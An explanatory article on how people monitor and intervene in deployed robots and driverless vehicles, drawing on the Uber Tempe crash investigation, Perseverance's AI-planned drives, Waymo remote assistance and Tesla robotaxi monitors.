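# External monitoring and human oversight of deployed robots

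## What it means to oversee a robot from outside

External oversight of robots means that people outside a machine watch what it does, advise it, stop it or study its records afterwards. It applies to robots that do at least part of their work without a person at the controls, such as driverless taxis, delivery drones, pavement robots that carry restaurant food, and humanoid robots in homes. Some of these people work in control rooms, which may be a few kilometres away or on another continent. Others, such as accident investigators and regulators, get involved after an incident. Companies need them because the robots can't yet handle every situation alone. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) calls it unrealistic to expect current driving automation to handle every traffic situation that a human driver manages. An overseer is a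 person who is assigned to monitor a robot and has the means to intervene, so the term excludes customers waiting for a delivery and passers-by who free a stuck robot.

On 24 March 2026 a Coco Robotics delivery robot crashed through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, gave two causes in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). Dull light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and a remote operator had decided to take the robot through the shelter, around one of its posts. Nobody was hurt, and Coco accepted the cost of the clean-up and repairs, according to AI Incident Database's *Coco Delivery Robot Reportedly Crashed into Chicago Bus Shelter*.

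To make a better decision, the operator would have needed to see the pane, or at least to know that bus shelters have glass walls even when the camera doesn't show them. A camera picture of clean glass in poor light mostly shows the street behind it. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is working on an ultrasonic sensor for this situation, because sound does not pass through glass and even a coarse reading would show that something is in the way. After the crash, Coco told its operators that robots should never go through a shelter, however clear the way looks. The operator also needed a way to change the robot's path, and plainly had one.

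### A definition, and where the overseer stands

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the degree that it makes harms less likely or less severe. This definition excludes screens that nobody has a duty to watch and attentive employees who have no way of acting. The paper warns in particular about arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

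Its architecture has two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system doing it, any people who work with that system, and the rules of the organisation around them. The oversight layer monitors the task layer and intervenes in it, and has its own task, staff, technology and organisation. The layers describe roles, and one person can hold both, as the Coco operator seems to have done. When choosing a path, the operator was doing the robot's job, and the check Coco describes came later, from the company.

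Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into three kinds. Real-time oversight means watching the task as it happens and halting, changing or overriding a single output before it does damage. Systemic oversight addresses patterns across outputs by recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system, or by changing the people and procedures around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Chicago had all three. The operators watched in real time. Coco's new instructions to its staff were a systemic correction. A competitor, Serve Robotics, also made one. Its robot had hit a different shelter two days before Coco's did, after three sensors failed at once, and Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. The city holds the compliance role, and the pilot programme that permits the robots lapses after May 2027 unless the City Council acts.

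The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), lists four things an overseer needs to be effective: epistemic access (a good enough view of the relevant facts), causal power, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Training and working conditions affect all four, but the first two also depend heavily on how the robot is built.

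### Three questions to ask of any robot

The most basic information a robot can expose about its decisions is raw sensor data, such as a camera feed. It may also transmit its interpretation, meaning the map or list of objects its software has derived from that data, and its plan, the path it is about to take. Some systems report their uncertainty, an estimate of how likely the interpretation is to be wrong, and most keep logs of some kind. An overseer who sees only the camera feed shares the camera's blind spots, such as glass. Seeing the interpretation as well lets the overseer notice when the software has marked open ground where they would expect a wall. An uncertainty estimate helps the overseer decide where to look only if it tends to be high when the software is wrong, which is far from guaranteed.

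The operating company's staff, its engineers, the robot's owner, an accident investigator or a regulator may review the information a robot exposes. They differ in how much time they have and what they can order. Control-room staff may have seconds to respond and authority over one robot, while an investigator may have months and a full set of records but can no longer prevent the crash.

Outside review can reduce a robot's autonomy or increase it. A robot can stay in control of its own movement when a person advises it, but it loses that control while a person steers it directly. A regulator can take a whole fleet off the road. However, a company or agency may let a robot do more because someone competent is checking the result.

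### Four forms of oversight

The Perseverance rover on Mars is an example of approval before action, in which the robot acts only after a person has accepted its plan. Mars is on average about 225 million km from Earth, too far for live steering (NASA, 2026). For 28 years, over several missions, human planners have instead planned each route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, which are fixed spots where the rover takes up new instructions.

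On 8 and 10 December 2025 the Mars rover Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, used the model to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital photographs and slope data, and to generate a continuous path with waypoints. The engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

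The engineers also reviewed the plans and made only minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. In one case, ground-level photographs gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the rover's drivers split the route more finely there. They could improve the plan because they had photographs the model had not received. With only the same orbital pictures, they would probably have had less to add. Anthropic also reports the engineers' estimate that the method will halve route-planning time, but Anthropic makes the model, and the demonstration covered only two drives.

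Approval before the drive covered the waypoints but left the rover some freedom between them, where its AutoNav system steers around obstacles. Planners rely on records to review those choices afterwards. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* replays the drive of 10 December, with black lines showing the path options that the rover's software was comparing from moment to moment, so that planners can work out why it took one and not another.

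Approval takes time. The rover's second drive took two and a half hours, and the rover held up no traffic while engineers on Earth read its plan. A taxi in the middle of a junction can't wait for someone to review its plan, so robots on Earth mostly work under other forms of oversight.

In continuous watching the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Everything then depends on that person's attention, and people are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring. (Legal and technical writers often describe this form as a human "on the loop", and approval of each output as a human "in the loop".)

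Help on request involves a person only when the robot, or a monitor attached to it, calls. Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’* describes how Serve's pavement robots can signal the company's office, where an operator looks through the cameras and guides the robot onward. The driverless taxi company Waymo works the same way. This arrangement is economical because one person can serve many robots, but it fails when a robot needs help and doesn't call. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says that frequent calls are a matter of cost, and that the danger lies in a vehicle that is "driving confused without realizing it". One response is a runtime monitor, which is separate software that checks the robot and raises the alarm on its behalf.

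After a robot has acted, reviewers can examine the records of what it did. This review came too late for the Chicago shelters, but it can lead to corrections for every robot in a fleet and every operator on the staff.

### Advice and control

When an overseer steps in, it matters whether that person advises the robot or controls it directly. The standard terms come from J3016, a document of the engineering body SAE International. It defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. In remote driving, the distant person performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. For robots other than vehicles, the usual word for direct control is teleoperation.

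Remote assistance can be hard to distinguish from remote driving, so Shi and colleagues propose a test based on where the person's input enters the driving software. The software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then operates the steering, throttle and brakes. If the vehicle processes the person's input only at the sensing or planning stage, the person is assisting. If the input goes to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving. The test does not depend on the equipment the person uses. Suppose a car stops for a dark patch that may be an object or a shadow, and a person responds by using a steering wheel and pedals to drive straight over it. If the car treats those movements only as evidence that the patch is harmless, this is still remote assistance.

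The practical difference is that the vehicle's software can verify the person's advice, plan around it or override it. Shi and colleagues point out that this protection can fail when the person tells the vehicle that a blocked-looking area is safe to enter. The advice may cause the software to disregard an object it had detected, and the vehicle may end up outside the conditions its makers designed it for. It can then no longer avoid collisions reliably, so Shi and colleagues regard continuous monitoring by the person as mandatory for that stretch.

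It is unclear from Hansen's account whether the Coco operator steered the robot or only picked its path. The difference may not have mattered, because a software veto helps when the robot has detected something the person missed, and here the glass was hard for both to see.

### What a delay does

Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and the overseer seeing it, or between the overseer sending a command and the robot receiving it. Engineers often measure the first delay "glass to glass", from the camera lens to the screen. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured it for a converted Kia Soul on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. They filmed a running clock beside its own image on the remote driver's monitor and compared the two readings 100 times. The delay averaged 202 milliseconds, with some readings above 300, and they estimated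 that the method was accurate to about 50 milliseconds.

The distance a vehicle covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 30 km/h a car moves 8.33 metres each second, so

8.33 m/s × 0.202 s ≈ 1.7 m.

The remote driver therefore always sees the car 1.7 metres behind its actual position. A command takes about another 23 milliseconds to reach the car, which moves 0.2 metres in that time. If the driver takes one second to understand the scene and react (a round figure for illustration), the car travels a little over 10 metres in total before it receives the command to brake. Testouri and colleagues judged their system safe only below 20 km/h.

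Better networks alone will not remove the delay. In Luxembourg a command and its reply took 47 milliseconds in total, so most of the 202-millisecond average delay must have come from capturing, compressing, decoding and displaying the video. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, warn that the camera's frame rate and the encoding and decoding of video can add significantly to the total. They put the usual target for remote driving at 100 to 150 milliseconds from end to end, which the Luxembourg average exceeds. They also cite earlier findings that remote drivers cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that varies.

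The acceptable delay depends on what the person is doing. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of American driverless car companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that nobody has established a corresponding limit for remote assistance. A stationary car can wait for advice over a slow link, but a moving car may act on an answer to a scene that has since changed. A signal takes about twenty minutes to travel each way between Earth and the Perseverance rover, so receiving a picture of trouble and sending the order to stop would take about forty minutes. In that time, the rover would cover about 65 metres at its average pace on 10 December.

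### Actions that nobody can take back

An overseer of ordinary software can often halt a program, restore an earlier copy and try again. A robot's physical actions are often harder to undo. In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit drove into a sand trap, and no later command could free it. It therefore matters more to catch an error before a robot acts, and reviewing the error afterwards can repair less of the damage.

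Stopping is also more complicated for a machine in the street. Designers provide for a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state that a robot can reach by itself when it cannot continue. For a car this typically means pulling over, and several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles are often designed to do so when they lose timely contact with remote staff. Published definitions differ on whether a remote assistant may order such a stop. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's new rules, lets the assistant prompt the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition, as long as the assistant does not drive it. An assistant who sees a child run into the road therefore has no role under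 the British definition but could prompt the vehicle to stop under the Californian draft, though with the delays described above the command might well arrive too late.

Stopping a robot is safe only if it stops in a safe place. On 15 January 2026, a Coco robot carrying an Uber Eats order stopped on railway tracks in Miami, and a Brightline passenger train destroyed it. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) reports that human "safety pilots" were monitoring the robot and that the cause was a hardware failure. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) quotes the man who filmed the collision as saying that the robot had been there for about 15 minutes. That is ample time for a person to notice, so latency of a few hundred milliseconds would not have mattered. But a command to drive on is useless if the hardware cannot carry it out. The remaining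 useful interventions were calling the railway or having somebody close enough to lift the robot off the tracks. No injuries were reported, but Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the federal accident investigators that he could imagine a far more severe collision.

The seminar group that Langer and colleagues convened on autonomous driving asked whether a safe state exists for a vehicle, and whether anyone can enforce it unconditionally. Regulators have begun to write rules around the idea without fully answering those questions. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. A draft of the regulations required manufacturers to report certain failures to reach a "mitigated risk condition", its term for a stop meant to reduce risk.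 SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from that April, noted that the requirement did not cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place. For example, a manufacturer would not have had to report a car that stopped itself on a level crossing under that requirement.

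## A person watching all the time and the Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, the onboard software and sensors that do all the driving. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when the software made a mistake. Conditions for continuous watching were good because she had only one car to look after, a direct view of the road, no network delay, and a steering wheel and brake pedal within reach.

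The main record of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The investigators had the car's logs and a video of the driver, so they could compare what the software registered with where she was looking.

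### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane. This worked badly for somebody crossing in the middle of a block, because the software discarded the earlier positions whenever it reclassified an object and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each apparently standing still or moving along the next lane.

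| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
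| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Driver takes the wheel |

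The car first detected the woman when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. It slowed slightly before the alert, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

Uber had built in the one-second gap between recognising the emergency and sounding the alert. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld the brakes for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. If the hazard was still there after the second had passed, the software braked up to its limit, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without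 braking hard to make the crash less severe.

When the software recognised the emergency in Tempe, the car already needed to brake harder than the software permitted to avoid the woman. The software still waited the full second before sounding the alert, which left 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40.5 mph, a car travels about 3.6 metres in that time.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched both off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. Without any action by the driver, the car missed her in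 17 of the 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. But when the British group Thatcham Research recreated the situation on a closed course with a crash dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber counted on the person in the driver's seat, so it put a car on the road with a delayed response and with Volvo's safety system disabled. The NTSB noted that Uber's replacement was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system.

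### What the driver could see and where she looked

The driver could watch the road through the windscreen. Uber had also mounted a tablet on the dashboard, which showed the route and the car's progress and let the driver tag unusual events with one or two touches. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly along the same stretch of road. The officer at the wheel could see a colleague in dark clothing, standing with a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

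The software recorded its changing classifications and predicted paths in a log that only investigators and engineers would see. The car made no sound when it kept reclassifying an object ahead or when it began its one-second wait. Even an attentive driver would have had to guess whether the software had registered the woman, because a car that is about to brake looks the same from the driver's seat as one that isn't. Showing all this information on the tablet might not have helped much, since the driver would have had to look away from the road to read it.

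The car did sound an alarm 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the crash, when the automated driving system was about to switch itself off. The driver took control three seconds later, tagged the event and soon switched the system back on. Alarms like this may encourage drivers to believe that the car will alert them whenever they need to take over. Uber had designed the car to be watched continuously, but the driver was behaving roughly as if she only needed to respond when alerted.

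She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the woman, and lasted about five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records show no interaction at that time.

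The NTSB also examined whether an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site, and from there a driver scanning the road normally should have noticed the woman. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it hit her. Because a driver might have seen her earlier, the investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice her and respond.

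### How Uber checked its drivers

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat beside them and recorded what the car did on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver in the Tempe crash had started her training in the second seat and switched to working alone on 25 October. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. A colleague in the next seat might have seen the pedestrian, and would very likely have objected to the television show.

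A camera in each car filmed the driver, so Uber could check on these overseers afterwards. Managers seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found through these checks that 18 drivers had broken the ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because the checks were so rare, the real number of offenders was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the Tempe driver before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

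The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising drivers ineffectively, and doing too little to counter their growing complacency, and it traced all three failures to the company's weak safety culture. It also cited as contributing factors the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk with drugs in her system that can impair judgement.

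This ranking puts the driver first, which is defensible because she broke a rule she knew and would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road. But the same investigation concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and that prolonged distraction like hers is a typical result. If so, Uber could have expected some of its 254 drivers in Tempe to stop watching. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He said Uber's managers had been complacent too, since they removed the second person from the cars when testing was going well.

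### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to notice rare events the longer they keep watch. It can affect even people who are trying hard to concentrate. Automation complacency is inadequate checking of an automated system, typically because the system has rarely failed before. The two can occur together but call for different remedies. Shorter shifts and regular breaks should help with vigilance decrement, but they will do less about complacency, because a rested driver may still believe that the car doesn't need watching.

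The driver's inattention in the Tempe crash looks mainly like complacency. The 26.5-second look away from the road came only about 15 minutes after the car entered public roads, and the show had been playing since before then. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. The driver had completed this 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the software in control, about 820 miles in total. Uber's company-wide records for the previous 18 months listed 37 other crashes and incidents during automated driving, and the test car had hit something in only two of them. Almost everything a driver experienced suggested that looking away for a few seconds was harmless.

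Researchers had described this pattern long before anyone tested driverless cars. In work the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found complacency in a 1993 study of people monitoring several simulated industrial systems at once. Metzger and Parasuraman reported it in air traffic control in 2001. Davies and Parasuraman concluded in a 1982 book on vigilance that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The investigators had also found inattention and overreliance on automation behind two crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

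Davies and Parasuraman's finding is a problem for any company that uses continuous watching as a temporary safeguard. As the software improves, failures become rarer, and the overseer becomes less alert and less likely to catch each one. The overall risk can still fall if the software improves faster than the person's attention declines. But a company can't assume that an overseer who caught most errors in an early version will catch the same share in later versions.

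To keep its drivers ready, Uber required them to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. This might help a driver act faster after noticing something, but it does little to help the driver notice it. Uber also rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown whether drivers followed the rule.

### Whether better driver monitoring solves the problem

One could argue that Uber's mistake was leaving its cameras unwatched, and that an automatic system would have caught the driver looking away from the road. Uber adopted such a system when it resumed testing in December 2018. A camera tracked the driver's gaze, and a chime sounded when the driver had looked away from the road for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act.

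The timing of the Tempe crash gives a rough idea of whether the chime could have helped. The driver's last look down began six seconds before impact, so a chime with a three-second threshold would have sounded three seconds before impact. Investigators estimated that she needed to be braking fully about two seconds before impact, which would have left her one second to look up, understand the scene and press the pedal. That estimate is cautious because it ignores the fact that a braking car covers less ground as it slows, so she may have had nearly two seconds. She had taken three seconds to respond to the alarm earlier in the trip, although that was not an emergency. A four-second threshold would have made a rescue even less likely.

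The report to the supervisor would have had a much better chance of preventing the crash, because it responds to a habit of looking away from the road as well as to a single look. The 26.5-second look would have triggered it 23 minutes before the crash, and probably on earlier trips too if she had behaved the same way. A supervisor who acted on the first such report could have taken her off the road. The benefit depends on the supervisor paying attention and being willing to act, and Uber had been weak on both.

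Gaze cameras also miss some distracted drivers at any threshold, because they measure only where the eyes point, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. A camera aimed at the driver also would not have fixed the software's failure to recognise a person crossing the road. NTSB concluded that adding the gaze camera and bringing back a second person "begins to address" the weaknesses in supervision, but it reported no measurements of how much either change improved drivers' attention.

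Uber's other changes relied less on the driver. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber also had the software keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

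Uber also cut its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. The distance a car needs to stop, once the brakes are on, is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. Police estimated that the Volvo could manage 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on Mill Avenue. From 44 mph (19.7 m/s) that gives

19.7² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21.6 m,

and from 25 mph (11.2 m/s) it gives about 7 metres. Lower speed helps an inattentive overseer as much as an attentive one, though it also means that the company learns less about how the car behaves in faster traffic.

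### Tesla's safety monitors

When Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it also put a person in each car. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer, known as a safety monitor, in the front seat. These monitors faced much the same difficulty as Uber's drivers because they were watching a car that needed them only occasionally.

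Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead (2026) in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running entirely without them. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla announced on 3 September that its taxis had driven more than a million miles with no monitor inside, up from 380,000 in late July.

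That same day Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, began carrying passengers in Austin. It has no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), so a monitor sitting in one would lack the controls that Uber's driver had. The next day the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, said it was evaluating the launch, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*. By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, although riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*.

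Tesla still keeps people in some of its cars. The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* describes a test fleet around Detroit in November 2026 with human test drivers and temporary steering wheels. Motorhead notes that in California Tesla still cannot offer paid rides without a driver.

Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the reports NHTSA had published for July 2025 to September 2026. Nineteen happened with a monitor on board and 24 without. A remote operator was driving in five of the crashes, two of which happened before Tesla began removing its monitors. One crash with a monitor and one without put somebody in hospital.

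The driverless cars seem to have crashed less often per mile in August and September than in the previous three months, although the newsletter takes the rise from nine crashes to 15 as a sign that the cars have become less safe. The first nine crashes happened in about 380,000 miles, or about one every 42,000 miles. The driverless fleet had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September, so the next 15 crashes averaged about one every 107,000 miles. This comparison assumes that both mileage figures count the same kind of driving, and the numbers of crashes are small.

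Neither rate measures the effect of removing the monitors. Measuring it would require the mileage of the cars that carried monitors, on similar roads and with similar software. It would also require a record of how often the monitors stepped in, because crash reports don't include crashes that monitors prevented.

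## A driverless car that asks for advice and the Austin school bus

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has no safety drivers in its taxis and nobody watching them continuously from a distance. When the automated driving system encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to a person in an office, whom Waymo calls a remote assistance agent. This avoids much of the trouble Uber had in Tempe, because an agent who has just received a question has a reason to look at the screen. The difficulty now is deciding how much the car should rely on the answer. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus, sent an agent a question about it, received a wrong answer and drove past while pupils were boarding.

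### From the question to the answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains the process to the public. Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, gave more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. The senator's office published the letter in one file with replies from six other companies. The first of those replies is *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

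The software starts every exchange by sending a request when extra context might help. According to McNamara, it may do so even when it could confidently proceed, so a request does not prove that the car is stuck. The system then finds an available agent certified for that kind of request. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. Others ask the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle.

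The agent can watch and rewind live video from the car's exterior cameras, and also sees a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected around the car. Neither of Waymo's accounts mentions an estimate of the software's confidence.

In most exchanges, the car asks a question and an agent answers it. In Waymo's example, a car reaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern and asks which lane they are meant to close. The agent can provide that kind of information, ask the car to use a particular lane, or draw a path for it to consider. One of Waymo's illustrations shows an agent suggesting a path that uses a private driveway, which the car would normally avoid, to make more room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. All of these inputs reach the software at the sensing or planning stage, so they count as assistance rather than remote driving under Shi and colleagues' test.

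The car stays in control and keeps responding to the road while it waits. McNamara writes that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. Replies take "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time for the signal to travel and for the agent to read and type. When the answer arrives, the software compares it with the current sensor data and can reject it. Waymo cites a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The company tests this behaviour in every software release.

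Once the car has moved on, the agent returns to a general pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet. Nobody is assigned to watch what the car does with the advice. Even with advice, the car may stop if its software determines that stopping is safest. Sometimes it can set off again by itself, but otherwise Waymo's roadside staff may have to drive it away.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

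Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That gives a supervision ratio (robots in service per overseer on duty) of about 43 to one. The true ratio is somewhat lower because some cars are charging or under repair at any moment. Waymo declined to give Markey its own figure, calling it confidential.

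The fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles by October, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty. McNamara expects to need fewer, because requests per mile have been falling as the software improves. An average ratio also does not show surges such as the one during the San Francisco blackout, when many cars requested help at once.

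About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for the Philippine ones. McNamara argues that distance matters less than the route through the network, since the two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that the delay for the Philippine centres is still two-thirds higher.

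The extra tenth of a second matters little for this kind of work. A car moving at 25 mph covers 1.1 metres in that time. If the agent takes five seconds to understand the scene and reply (an assumed figure), a car that keeps moving at that speed covers 56 metres, wherever the agent is located.

Waymo gives its hardest work to its Event Response Team, made up of its most experienced agents, all based in the United States. They deal with collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for reports to regulators and arrange towing. After a Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl reported minor injuries.

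The team also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road and can't get fully onto the shoulder, a team member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. When a car blocks the way elsewhere, someone at the scene may have to drive it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin who moved a Waymo taxi during an emergency. He took about 30 seconds to get in. He then spent nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, switching off the driving system and driving the car to a parking garage.

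### Seven companies compared

Markey wrote to seven American companies on 3 February 2026, and his office published its findings at the end of March. The table combines those findings with details from the companies' letters. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and the other six companies work mainly on passenger cars and shuttles.

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Where the staff work | Driving licence | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
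|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 typically, 500 at worst | Michigan | US | No |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | US | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | US, for at least three years | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
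| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States | US | No |

No federal rule sets a limit for any of these columns, although California has its own licence rules for remote staff. Working conditions differ just as widely. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's agents work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo measures its agents on accuracy and response time, which gives them some reason to answer quickly. It also suspends an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained.

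Tesla is the only one of the seven whose remote staff may drive a car in ordinary traffic. In her reply to Markey, Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, described this as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph (about 16 km/h). Testouri and colleagues judged their own remote driving system safe below 20 km/h. Low speed limits the damage, but some risk remains, since a remote operator was driving in five of the Tesla robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counted.

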